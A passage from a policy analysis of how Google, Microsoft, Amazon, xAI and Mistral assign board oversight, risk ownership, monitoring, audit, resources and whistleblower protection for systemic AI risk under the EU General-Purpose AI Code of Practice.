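Anthropic has not yet written the higher standard into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains at version 3.4. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's recent steps over time. Until then, the two officers could presumably relax the standard without the board approval that a policy change requires.

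## How Google, Microsoft and Amazon assign responsibility within large groups

OpenAI and Anthropic do little except build AI models and sell access to them. At Google, Microsoft and Amazon, one unit builds the models, other units put them into products, and the parent company's board oversees this work along with the group's other businesses. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also oversees advertising, YouTube, cloud computing and Waymo's driverless cars, for example.

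In a group like this, some systemic risk can end up being no unit's responsibility. The head of research may be responsible for a model's risks during training but have no say over the cloud business that later sells it. Someone monitoring risk from inside the research unit may miss what happens in the products, and someone monitoring it from headquarters may hear of a worrying test result weeks later, in a summary. A board committee may have systemic risk on a long agenda and hardly discuss it.

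Large groups have resources that younger companies often lack, such as independent directors, established internal audit departments and senior executives who are not involved in AI research. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably all qualify for the presumption that they meet Measure 8.1 using people they already have. On the public evidence, none of them has yet given those people all the necessary tasks.

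### Google's framework and the company behind it

Google's public safety policy is the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April by Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document for their legal duties, but Google does not appear to have done so. A GovAI researcher, who had earlier argued that separate documents were unnecessary, tentatively welcomed this in a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

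The Frontier Safety Framework is therefore probably also the public version of the Framework that the Code requires. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks of misaligned models and automated AI research, roughly the same risks that the Code lists. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) described the annual review as a check on the management of "systemic risk", which is the Code's term.

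Version 3.1 has a new three-sentence section on governance. Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which is almost the wording of Measure 8.1, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The section does not define the responsibilities or assign them to anyone. As the GovAI researcher points out, a reader cannot tell who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

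Elsewhere in the document, Google gives the main decisions to "the appropriate governance function". If a model has reached one of Google's capability thresholds, this function must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. It can also exempt small, private releases from the full capability assessment.

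Who performs this function matters because Google's criteria leave a lot of discretion. For example, they allow Google to treat the added risk of a release as low because other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument. Google has no comparable public rule, so executives with an interest in the launch may be able to accept the argument on their own.

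Google also does not identify the provider in its framework. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), "Google" means Google LLC, an American company that Alphabet wholly owns. The provider needs an authorised representative in the EU if it is Google LLC, but not if it is an EU subsidiary, as it is at OpenAI.

In either case, Alphabet's board is the highest body that can supervise the provider. The Code's "management body" most naturally means a body within the signatory itself, and Alphabet's board belongs to the signatory's parent. But the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are often employees of the group, which would make them weak overseers. A committee of Alphabet's independent directors would serve the rule's purpose much better, and could qualify as a "suitable independent body" even on that reading. Google could remove the doubt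 by stating in its Framework which company is the provider and which Alphabet committee oversees it.

### The councils

Google's framework no longer names the three councils that version 2.0 listed. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, was to periodically review how Google was implementing the framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page still lists at least two of the councils and their leaders. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes two other bodies, the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council.

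| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does | Closest role in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google has not named the members | Approves model releases | Ownership |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs: Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility | Reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles; advises research and product teams | Support and monitoring, in part |
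| AGI Safety Council | Led by Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist | Works to protect against extreme risks from future AGI systems | Ownership or support |
| Trust and Compliance Council | Google's framework did not name the members | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 | Possibly monitoring |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises the board and management on AGI | None; it only advises |

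The Launch Review forum is the most important of these for the release decisions that Measure 4.2 covers. It is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most releases, although Google does not say so in the framework.

The forum reviews models, and Google uses other reviews for the many applications it builds on them. This division makes sense because the same model can be harmless in a photo editor and risky in a program that controls a web browser. But problems could arise if the forum approves a model on the assumption that only vetted customers can use its strongest hacking abilities, and the cloud business wants to widen access a year later. The people reviewing the cloud product may see this as an ordinary commercial change, and the people who approved the model may never hear of it.

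Version 3.1 partly addresses this problem by allowing Google to revise its safety case (the structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable) based on monitoring after launch. Material revisions go back to the governance function. But someone has to notice that the change in the cloud product affects the safety case. Measure 8.1 would give that job to one risk owner with authority over both research and products, or to two owners who have to coordinate. Google has not publicly named anyone under either arrangement. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, oversees both research and products, but he cannot follow individual product changes himself and would need to give managers below him defined parts of the task.

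### Whether a council of executives can oversee risk

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the companies' documents with the Code. It listed Google's three councils under oversight, and also listed the AGI Safety Council under monitoring. This fairly describes their work, since they reviewed plans and checked implementation. But under Measure 8.1, oversight also depends on who does the reviewing, and executives cannot supervise themselves. A council of Google executives that approves releases is therefore exercising ownership rather than oversight.

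The argument is better for councils whose members come from outside the unit that builds the models. If Google's Trust and Compliance Council consists of lawyers and compliance staff from the wider company, it can judge Google DeepMind's work without being committed to a launch date. A small laboratory would struggle to assemble such a group. The Code calls for monitors to be independent of the researchers in this way, so the council could support an executive who holds that role. But oversight requires independence from management as a whole, which the council would still lack.

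The AGI Futures Council is harder to classify as an oversight body or not, because it includes Alphabet directors but they sit alongside the managers they supervise. Its topics include the benefits of AGI and "scientific moonshots" as well as safety. It makes recommendations, and Google does not describe it as having any power to demand changes. It probably helps oversight mainly by letting some directors learn about the technology before they have to vote on it.

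### Alphabet's board

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee looks well suited to the oversight role. Under its charter, adopted on 22 October 2025, it has three members, all independent directors: Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The committee meets at least four times a year, can investigate any matter with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire outside advisers at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk and compliance can go to the committee directly at any time.

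The committee has these powers because of an antitrust dispute. Shareholders sued Alphabet's directors for allegedly allowing anticompetitive behaviour, and in the 2025 settlement Alphabet agreed to create the committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Board-level risk committees are still uncommon, according to Kohler's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*, so Alphabet now has a structure that many companies would need to build.

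The charter does not mention AI. The committee covers principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and compliance with foreign laws, so it can ask whether Google is complying with the AI Act. But these are risks "facing Alphabet and its businesses", whereas systemic risk is the risk of harm to the public. The two overlap, because a disaster caused by Gemini would be very expensive for Alphabet. But a committee that considers only the company's losses could accept a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

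In response to a proposal to assign AI oversight to the Audit Committee, Alphabet said that its full board oversees AI together with the Audit Committee, the Risk and Compliance Committee, and the Compensation Committee. It argued that broad charters let the board be "flexible and nimble" as risks change. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian investor group, quotes this response in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), which urged shareholders to vote for the proposal.

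No single committee of Alphabet's board is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, which is a reasonable way to run a board but fits Measure 8.1 badly. Alphabet's charter makes the fit worse because the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly. If the full board oversees AI directly, the committee may have no formal responsibility for it. The full board also includes Pichai and Google's two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, none of whom Alphabet counts as independent.

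SHARE argues that spreading the work like this weakens accountability and cites a survey that found 63% of the hundred largest listed American companies had assigned AI to a specific committee. SHARE was campaigning for the proposal and was mainly concerned with human rights, but its criticism applies equally to systemic risk. The board recommended voting against the proposal, and shareholders rejected it in June 2026.

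Alphabet could solve this problem and keep its flexibility. The full board could continue to discuss AI strategy while the Risk and Compliance Committee took formal responsibility for systemic risk under the Code. Either a sentence in the charter or a board resolution that Google recorded in its Framework would be enough. Such a resolution may already exist. If so, the AI Office should find it in the unredacted document.

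### Who monitors risk at Google

Google has not publicly named an executive responsible for monitoring systemic risk. Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, is a poor candidate because he is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Google would have to show that this title does not include responsibility for research, as Anthropic would for its chief science officer. A similar concern applies to Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, because she helps to run a unit whose core business is research.

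Helen King, vice president for responsibility, and Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, are better candidates. Neither title suggests control over research or products, and Richardson has the added advantage of working outside Google DeepMind. But they may not be senior enough. The monitor must belong to the management body in its executive function, and a vice president in a group of Alphabet's size may be several levels below the chief executive. King may count as a senior executive of Google DeepMind but not of Google LLC, so whether she qualifies could depend on which company is the provider and whose executives the test covers.

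Google could avoid the problem by choosing a more senior monitor, such as Alphabet's chief legal officer, and having King's and Richardson's teams do the technical work. The monitor could then use the direct access to the Risk and Compliance Committee that the charter already provides.

### Internal audit

Assurance is the responsibility where older companies have the clearest advantage. Under Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, the committee reviews the appointment of the head of internal audit and oversees the department's independence, annual plan and performance. The committee's chair also meets the head of internal audit alone at least once a quarter. The charter was last revised on the day the Risk and Compliance Committee adopted its own. The same three directors sit on both committees, so an audit finding about AI would not need to pass from one group of directors to another.

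Alphabet's existing internal audit provides nearly everything the Code calls for in internal assurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing similar for systemic risk. They might have to hire auditors, give them authority and persuade researchers to cooperate, whereas Alphabet would only have to add systemic risk to its annual audit plan.

There is no public evidence that it has done so. The Audit Committee's own risk remit covers finance, operations and infrastructure. The Frontier Safety Framework lists "auditing", alongside monitoring and alignment training, as an example of a safeguard that Google might apply to a model. The word does not refer to the internal audit department.

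Auditors trained on financial controls can establish whether the Launch Review forum received a complete risk assessment, who approved it and whether anyone recorded an objection. But they would probably not notice if the testers had given the model too few attempts at a hacking exercise. Alphabet would need to add technical staff or outside specialists before its existing audit department could give the board a useful opinion on whether the assessments are adequate.

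Google already uses outside specialists to test its models. For Gemini 3, these included the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for biological and related threats, cyber-attacks and manipulation. These tests help Google decide whether a model is dangerous, but they count as assurance in the Code's sense only if somebody also uses them to tell the board whether Google's own processes work. Google could ask the same organisations to do this by comparing their results with Google's and reporting any large differences to the Risk and Compliance Committee.

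The public evidence does not show that Google qualifies for the presumption. Google has a suitable committee without a clear mandate, possible risk owners and monitors whom it has not publicly assigned to those roles, and an audit department with no stated role in AI risk. This is a better starting point than the thin governance section suggests, because Google mostly needs to make decisions about its existing staff and directors.

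### Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud business sells OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own. OpenAI remains the provider of its models, so Microsoft's assignment of responsibility under the Code concerns the models Microsoft develops itself.

Microsoft's frontier framework, published in February 2025, leaves the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. The officers receive test results from before and after safeguards are applied, with a recommendation explaining why the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This process is more specific than anything in Google's framework, and helps explain Microsoft's high score for risk owners in SaferAI's study.

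These officers are less clearly owners in the Code's sense, because someone who runs an AI governance programme may have no authority over research or products. Such a person would be well placed to monitor risks but not to own them. Microsoft may therefore have the opposite problem to Anthropic, in that a reasonably independent person approves the release but nobody who builds the model is clearly responsible for its risks. It could fix this by making the head of its model-building unit the owner and leaving the governance officers with monitoring and a veto.

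SHARE points out that the charter of one of Microsoft's standing board committees includes responsible AI, and links to the charter of the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. This puts Microsoft much closer to the Code on oversight than Alphabet. However, responsible AI also covers matters such as bias and transparency, and the committee deals with environmental and social policy as well. Microsoft would have to show that the committee regularly examines the systemic risks of the company's own models.

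Under Microsoft's framework, implementation is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, which is a stronger written commitment on assurance than Google's or Amazon's. To meet the Code's description of assurance, Microsoft would still need to say who gives the board an opinion on its systemic risk processes and how often.

### Amazon

Amazon resells other developers' models, including Anthropic's, and in February 2025 it published a framework for its own. If a model exceeds one of Amazon's critical capability thresholds, the team that ran the tests must report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

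Amazon's choice of recipients is good. The senior vice president runs the work that creates the risk, and so is the obvious person to own it. The chief security officer and the lawyers would not normally run research or products, so either could provide someone to monitor the risk. Sending them all the same report also makes it difficult for the development unit to withhold a bad result, which is a particular danger in a large group.

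But receiving a report is a smaller task than monitoring, and a report is required only after the testers conclude that the model exceeds a threshold. Under such a rule, nobody outside the development unit at the hypothetical Halden would have had to hear about the first hacking result, which was just below the threshold, so nobody independent could have ordered the second round. Amazon could close this gap by sending the chief security officer every set of results.

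Amazon's framework does not name a board committee for systemic risk or give internal auditors a role, so the company has not publicly shown either oversight or assurance. As a listed company, Amazon has an audit committee of independent directors, which could oversee systemic risk and receive assurance reports.

Amazon's and Microsoft's 2025 documents predate the final Code, so any Framework either company has since given the AI Office may assign these roles differently. An official should first look for a board committee in Amazon's Framework and, in Microsoft's, for an owner who runs the unit that builds the models.

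## How xAI and Mistral assign responsibility

xAI and Mistral AI have made less public about their division of responsibilities than most of the other likely systemic-risk developers that signed the Code. xAI's framework has two sentences on governance, and Mistral does not appear to have published a framework at all. xAI belongs to a large group that Elon Musk both runs and controls, so its main difficulty is independent oversight. Mistral may be small enough for the Code's lighter rules, which would change what it has to show.

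### What follows from signing one chapter

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its reasons, from a statement of 31 July 2025. xAI supported the part of the rules that promotes safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

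A company that signs the chapter makes all ten of its commitments, so Commitment 8 applies to xAI just as it does to OpenAI or Google. The chapters xAI declined concern separate duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, including documenting the model, informing companies that build on it, and having a policy to comply with EU copyright law. xAI still has these duties but must demonstrate compliance in its own way, for example with documentation in a format it has designed.

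xAI has also resisted disclosure rules in the United States. In *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), it is challenging a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data.

### Which company is the provider

xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026. Five months later it took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

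The provider is most likely still xAI LLC. The June 2026 framework and the California case both name this company, and a brief in that case still used the name in late July, after the first rebranding. The European Commission's list of signatories still included xAI in September.

A new brand does not affect a provider's duties or its signature, but moving its models to another company in the group could, because that company might become the provider. Two press reports give some reason to check whether this has happened. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Grok 4.6 as SpaceX's model. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, reported that the AI unit had introduced Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX was about to acquire. If SpaceX became the provider, it would need to sign the Code or show compliance by other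 means.

There is no public sign that the merger changed who is responsible for systemic risk. The June framework took effect more than four months after the merger but does not mention SpaceX, its board or its executives.

### What xAI's framework assigns

xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June, draws its four main risk categories from the Code and cites the Code's safety chapter in its footnotes. It is therefore probably the public version of the Framework that the Code requires.

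xAI designates "risk owners", who must reduce the risks it has identified and watch for critical incidents. It does not give their job titles or say which risks each of them owns. The governance section refers to internal structures designed to meet legal requirements and to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", the same phrase OpenAI uses.

xAI promises to release a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, but it does not specify who makes this determination. If the risks are not acceptable, the Code requires a signatory to assess them again before going ahead. xAI lists another assessment among the things it "may" do. At the hypothetical Halden, the chief risk officer ordered the second round of hacking tests, but nobody in xAI's framework clearly has that power.

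The previous version, which xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December, was more specific in several ways:

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for release | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK | Risk tiers, with no figures |
| Audit | Risk owners carry out periodic audits of how xAI implements the framework | No audit of the framework |
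| Staff concerns | Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" is one way to learn of incidents |

Removing the figures gives more discretion to a decision-maker whom xAI has not identified. Measure 4.1 requires measurable criteria for the main systemic risks, so the version the AI Office holds should still contain some. The audits xAI dropped were a limited check because the risk owners were auditing their own work, but xAI has not publicly given the task to anyone else. It may still follow all these practices internally.

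### Applying the test to xAI

On the public evidence, xAI does not show that it qualifies for the presumption in Measure 8.1:

| Responsibility | What xAI has made public | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | No board committee or independent body | Not shown |
| Risk ownership | Risk owners, without titles or areas | In part |
| Risk support and monitoring | Legal and compliance reviews; no executive | Not shown |
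| Risk assurance | Outside examinations of information security; no internal audit role for systemic risk | Not shown |

xAI cannot rely on the lighter rules. It had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*, and it belongs to a much larger group. Its models are also close to the frontier. Axios reported in August that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index. xAI would therefore find it hard to argue that its risks are too modest for a full set of arrangements.

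#### Owners whom outsiders cannot identify

xAI would probably find ownership the easiest responsibility to fix. It needs to state which executives own the risks and which managers are responsible for particular areas. For now, an outsider cannot tell whether the roles are filled. This matters at a company with high turnover: Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported in February that half of xAI's founding team had left, and that two co-founders and at least six other researchers had gone within a few weeks.

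SpaceXAI's job advertisement *Sr. Security Engineer* also describes the company as having a "flat organizational structure". Measure 8.1 allows for this, but a flat organisation still needs to distinguish the executive who owns a risk from the people who run the tests. The engineer would "own" compliance with AI governance rules, which could help a monitor. But the monitor must be an executive, and an engineer several levels down would have trouble challenging the head of research.

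xAI may have assigned no owner to the risk that Grok generates sexualised images of women and children. WIRED reported on a letter to SpaceX investors criticising xAI for letting Grok generate thousands of such images. In the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the Code, the examples of risks that a signatory must consider include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Neither is among xAI's four main categories. xAI says it may identify other risks, and it might conclude that this one is not systemic, but someone has to make that judgement and be accountable for it.

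#### Monitoring

The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that xAI had identified no internal body to support and monitor its risk management. The June framework does not identify one either. It makes the risk owners responsible for watching for incidents, so the people who manage a risk are also the first to judge whether something has gone wrong.

SpaceX's finance chief or general counsel could do the monitoring if neither runs research or products. As at Google, there is some doubt whether a parent company executive counts as part of the provider's own management body. xAI could avoid this problem by also making that person an officer of xAI LLC, with a technical team and access to the models.

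### Independent oversight under a controlling owner

A risk owner needs the authority to stop a training run or pay for better safeguards. Musk's position has the advantage that nobody at xAI has more authority than he does. At a company where power is divided among many people, a risk owner might spend weeks persuading colleagues.

Oversight is much harder to arrange at SpaceX. The board has to question the chief executive's decisions, but he is also the controlling shareholder and can normally replace directors who displease him. Google's founders control Alphabet through their votes too, but neither is its chief executive.

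The provider, xAI LLC, may not have a board, because the owner of an American limited liability company can manage it directly. If xAI LLC has no board, nobody within it performs the supervisory function, and xAI has to rely on SpaceX's board or an independent body.

SpaceX's audit committee is the obvious candidate. SpaceX was planning a stock market listing when Nolan wrote about the departures, and American stock exchanges require listed companies, even those controlled by one shareholder, to have an audit committee of independent directors. Such a committee could fit the wording of Measure 8.1 if it were given formal responsibility for systemic risk.

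That might earn the presumption without producing much independence, since the exchanges' rules mainly concern a director's ties to the listed company. A director could satisfy them and still have money in Musk's other businesses. To show that its oversight works, xAI would need to go further than the Code's wording:

- The committee's members have no significant financial ties to Musk or his other companies.
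- They serve fixed terms, and xAI tells the AI Office if one of them leaves early and why.
- The monitor and the head of internal audit report to the committee directly.
- The committee can commission outside tests without Musk's approval.
- If Musk goes ahead against its advice, xAI records the objection and his reasons.

Musk would still make the final decision on each release, as the Code allows, but he would find it harder to ignore a warning without leaving a record.

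An independent council like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a stronger alternative, provided Musk could not dismiss its members at will. It would also suit a provider without a board. The investors' letter called for xAI to publish a safety and governance plan if it keeps developing frontier models, and the council's powers would belong in such a plan.

### Mistral's unpublished framework

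Mistral signed all three chapters, so it must have a Framework if any of its models poses systemic risk. No published version is known. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with public policies, including xAI but not Mistral, and the *AI Safety Index* found none from Mistral up to June 2026. Known public documents therefore don't show who oversees, owns or monitors systemic risk at Mistral, or whether the company qualifies for the presumption.

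This does not prove a breach, because the Code does not always require publication. For example, a company need not publish if all its models are about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer.

Mistral would have some difficulty relying on that exemption now. On 6 October 2026, it introduced Mistral Large 4, its most capable model, and described it as state of the art among open models for business tasks that include cybersecurity. To use the exemption for this model, Mistral would need a reference model at least as capable of cyber-attacks, and enough information about that reference model to compare the two.

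The safety chapter may also not apply to Mistral at all. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, and the usual estimate of training compute counts only those in use. By that estimate, the model exceeds 10^25 operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, a large amount but feasible for a large developer. If Mistral used fewer, Commitment 8 would bind it only if another of its models posed systemic risk or the Commission designated this one.

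#### Who supervises the executives

Mistral AI's *Legal Notice* identifies the company as a French simplified joint-stock company, with Arthur Mensch as chief executive. If this company is the provider, it needs no authorised representative, like OpenAI Ireland.

French law requires a company of Mistral's type to have a president but leaves most other governance to its articles of association. Mistral may therefore have a board with supervisory powers, an advisory board without them, or no board. French companies must file their articles with the commercial register, where anyone can consult them. The articles are a good place to start in judging Mistral's oversight, though they are unlikely to mention systemic risk.

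### Whether Mistral qualifies for the lighter rules

Mistral raised €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025, so its balance sheet is almost certainly above the limits for both small and mid-sized companies. (The €15,000 of capital in its legal notice is only the nominal value of its shares.) Since meeting one of the two financial limits is enough, Mistral's status depends on its staff and turnover:

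| Mistral's staff and turnover | Status | What it would need for the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Under 250 staff and at most €50 million | SME | One supervisory board member to lead oversight, an executive to monitor, and periodic assessments by the board |
| Under 750 staff and at most €150 million | SMC | The same |
| 750 staff or more, or over €150 million | Neither | A board committee or independent body, a monitor who runs neither research nor products, and an internal audit function or equivalent |

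Mistral is probably too large for the first category. It may also be too large for the second, since it trains very large models and sells to banks, manufacturers and governments, but this needs checking against its accounts.

Under the EU definitions, a company normally loses its status only after exceeding the limits in two consecutive financial years. If Mistral had 600 employees throughout and its turnover first exceeded €150 million in 2026, it would remain an SMC on its 2026 accounts and would lose that status only if turnover was also above the limit in 2027.

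The change would matter most for monitoring. If Mistral's chief scientist had been doing the monitoring, another executive would have to take over for the company to keep the presumption. Smaller companies may also provide less detail in their Model Reports where their size makes this necessary, and can ask the AI Office to help them give outside evaluators access to their models.

Mistral should appoint a separate monitor before it has to, because finding someone who understands the models but does not build them takes time. The AI Office could reasonably ask why the developer of a leading open model still relies on a concession for small companies. Mistral should also record in its Framework which size category it claims and which year's accounts support the claim.

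### The decision to release the weights

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which makes it unusually important that independent checks happen before release. If a danger emerges after launch, Mistral cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a model from its service. Mistral also has little means of seeing how people use the downloaded weights.

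Mistral first released Mistral Large 4 as a preview on its own service. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported on 29 October that companies could download it. The Code lists staged releases like this one as an example of a safety measure, because the developer can learn from the preview before making the model downloadable, which is irreversible.

However, Mistral announced on the first day of the preview that it would release the weights at the end of the month. It was also still refining the model, so the released version may have differed from the one it first tested. A monitor would need to check the final version and be able to delay the release if the preview revealed a problem. Mistral's records for those three weeks should show whether anyone outside research and product development could delay the release, and what evidence they saw before it happened.

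## Resources, staff independence and protection for people who raise concerns

An executive with the power to delay a release also needs engineers and computers to run tests, and colleagues who will pass on bad news. Measure 8.2 of the Code covers resources, and Measure 8.3 covers the culture in which people use them. Neither contains a presumption, like the one in Measure 8.1, that a company complies if it adopts a standard arrangement.

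### Resources under Measure 8.2

A signatory must ensure that its management body oversees how the company allocates resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the company's models and must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

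The Measure sets no minimum for any of these, and the board does not have to approve every budget. But a board can hardly oversee an allocation without knowing what the monitor and the auditors asked for and what they received. Board papers showing both the requests and the allocations would be good evidence of compliance. The duty also covers all four responsibilities, so a company with hundreds of safety researchers could still fall short if its head of internal audit had no staff who could interpret test logs.

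The chief risk officer needs computing power to run tests, a need that is easy to overlook. At the hypothetical company Halden, the chief risk officer ordered a second round of hacking tests because the model seemed to have had too few attempts. If the first round allowed 10 attempts at each of the 20 exercises and the second allows 100, the total rises from 200 attempts to 2,000. In the weeks before a launch, the research and product teams want the same processors. If the chief scientist controls them, the chief risk officer can order the test but can't run it without the chief scientist's permission. Halden could avoid this by reserving some computing power for the chief risk officer to use without that permission.

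A company's Framework need not contain figures, because Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description of the measures the company takes to follow the chapter. That description should include how the board oversees resources. METR's (2025) outline framework, which is based on the Code, has separate headings for resources and risk culture. Companies have less official guidance here than on Measure 8.1, because the European Commission's study of October 2026 concentrates on that Measure.

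### What companies have disclosed about resources

The most specific figure is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. OpenAI noted that the percentage varies substantially between workloads.

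The one-fifth estimate covers only monitoring and leaves out capability tests, alignment research and audits, so it does not show what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. This helps the people who run the monitoring, because their resources grow with the activity and they don't have to argue for a new budget each time.

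Disclosures about the other resources are harder to connect to the four responsibilities:

| Resource | What is public | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People | Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment | How many people work for a monitor or an auditor |
| Money | Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years; its Risk and Compliance Committee can hire advisers at the company's expense | How much of this concerns AI |
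| Information | At least 200 Anthropic employees can read unredacted Risk Reports; Alphabet's committee has full access to records and staff | Whether monitors and auditors see raw test results as they come in |
| Computing power | OpenAI's estimate for monitoring | How much is available for tests, and who controls it |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety, but OpenAI's announcement gave no budget or staff numbers. Its reply to The Next Web about its preparedness team gave no headcount either. Splitting a central team among engineering groups also makes a headcount harder to establish, because specialists may divide their time between risk and product work.

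OpenAI's public framework summary includes one general remark about resources, in the section on security, but no figures. Google has three sentences on governance and xAI has two, also without figures, and Mistral has no known public framework. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks predate the final Code, so neither company wrote them with Measure 8.2 in mind. The AI Office can ask all of these companies for their resource figures.

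### Risk culture under Measure 8.3

Measure 8.3 requires a signatory to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people who manage systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The Measure gives seven examples of indicators. The right-hand column below lists suggested evidence for judging each one.

| Example indicator | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
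| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework to staff | Whether staff know who monitors systemic risk |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Recorded objections, including some that changed a decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus terms and reporting lines of the people who run or check tests |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the Framework | The questions, the response rate and several years of results |
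| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports | The number of reports, the time each took and what changed |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy on a public website; dated notices to staff |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform authorities about systemic risks | What later happened to the pay, duties and jobs of people who did so |

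The Code lists these as examples joined by "and/or", so a company that runs no anonymous surveys can comply if it has another good way of learning what its staff think. A company could also have all the policies and still fall short because employees don't trust them.

Some of the indicators need to be read together. If a company of a thousand people receives no internal reports in a year, its staff may have no concerns or may be afraid to voice them, and an anonymous survey would help to tell which. OpenAI's public summary contains no survey results. A rough substitute is the open letter of July 2026 calling for a slowdown in frontier development. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand staff members of top AI companies signed it. The letter suggests that many felt able to disagree openly with the pace their employers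 had set, but because people chose whether to sign, it does not establish what the average employee thinks.

Incentives are a particular problem at companies that pay staff partly in shares, because employees whose savings depend on the next launch have a reason to interpret doubtful test results favorably. The same is true of an executive who monitors risk. A company could reduce this conflict by having the board's risk committee set that executive's pay without regard to launch dates or the share price.

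### What the companies say about raising concerns

The public frameworks contain little about employees who disagree with a decision. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a safety incident but describes no protection for the employee. xAI uses the same phrase and has dropped its earlier promises of anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

At Anthropic, reports of possible breaches of the safety policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps make the decisions that staff are most likely to question. Complaints about the officer therefore need another route, such as to a director or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Alphabet lets managers responsible for risk and compliance go straight to a board committee. This is valuable, but it does not help a junior researcher who doubts a test.

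The frameworks alone are not enough to rank these companies on whistleblower protection, because a company may publish its whistleblower policy separately. The *AI Safety Index* is not enough either, because its governance grades combine the treatment of whistleblowers with the company's legal structure.

OpenAI describes how the company will report incidents to authorities, but not whether employees are free to contact a regulator. The Code has a similar gap. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report serious incidents, including to the AI Office. The Code lists telling employees about the whistleblower policy each year only as an example of good practice.

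### How EU whistleblower law applies

Unlike the indicators, the EU's whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, is binding. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to people who report infringements of the Act from 2 August 2026. Under the Code's recitals, Measure 8.3 does not affect the directive's obligations.

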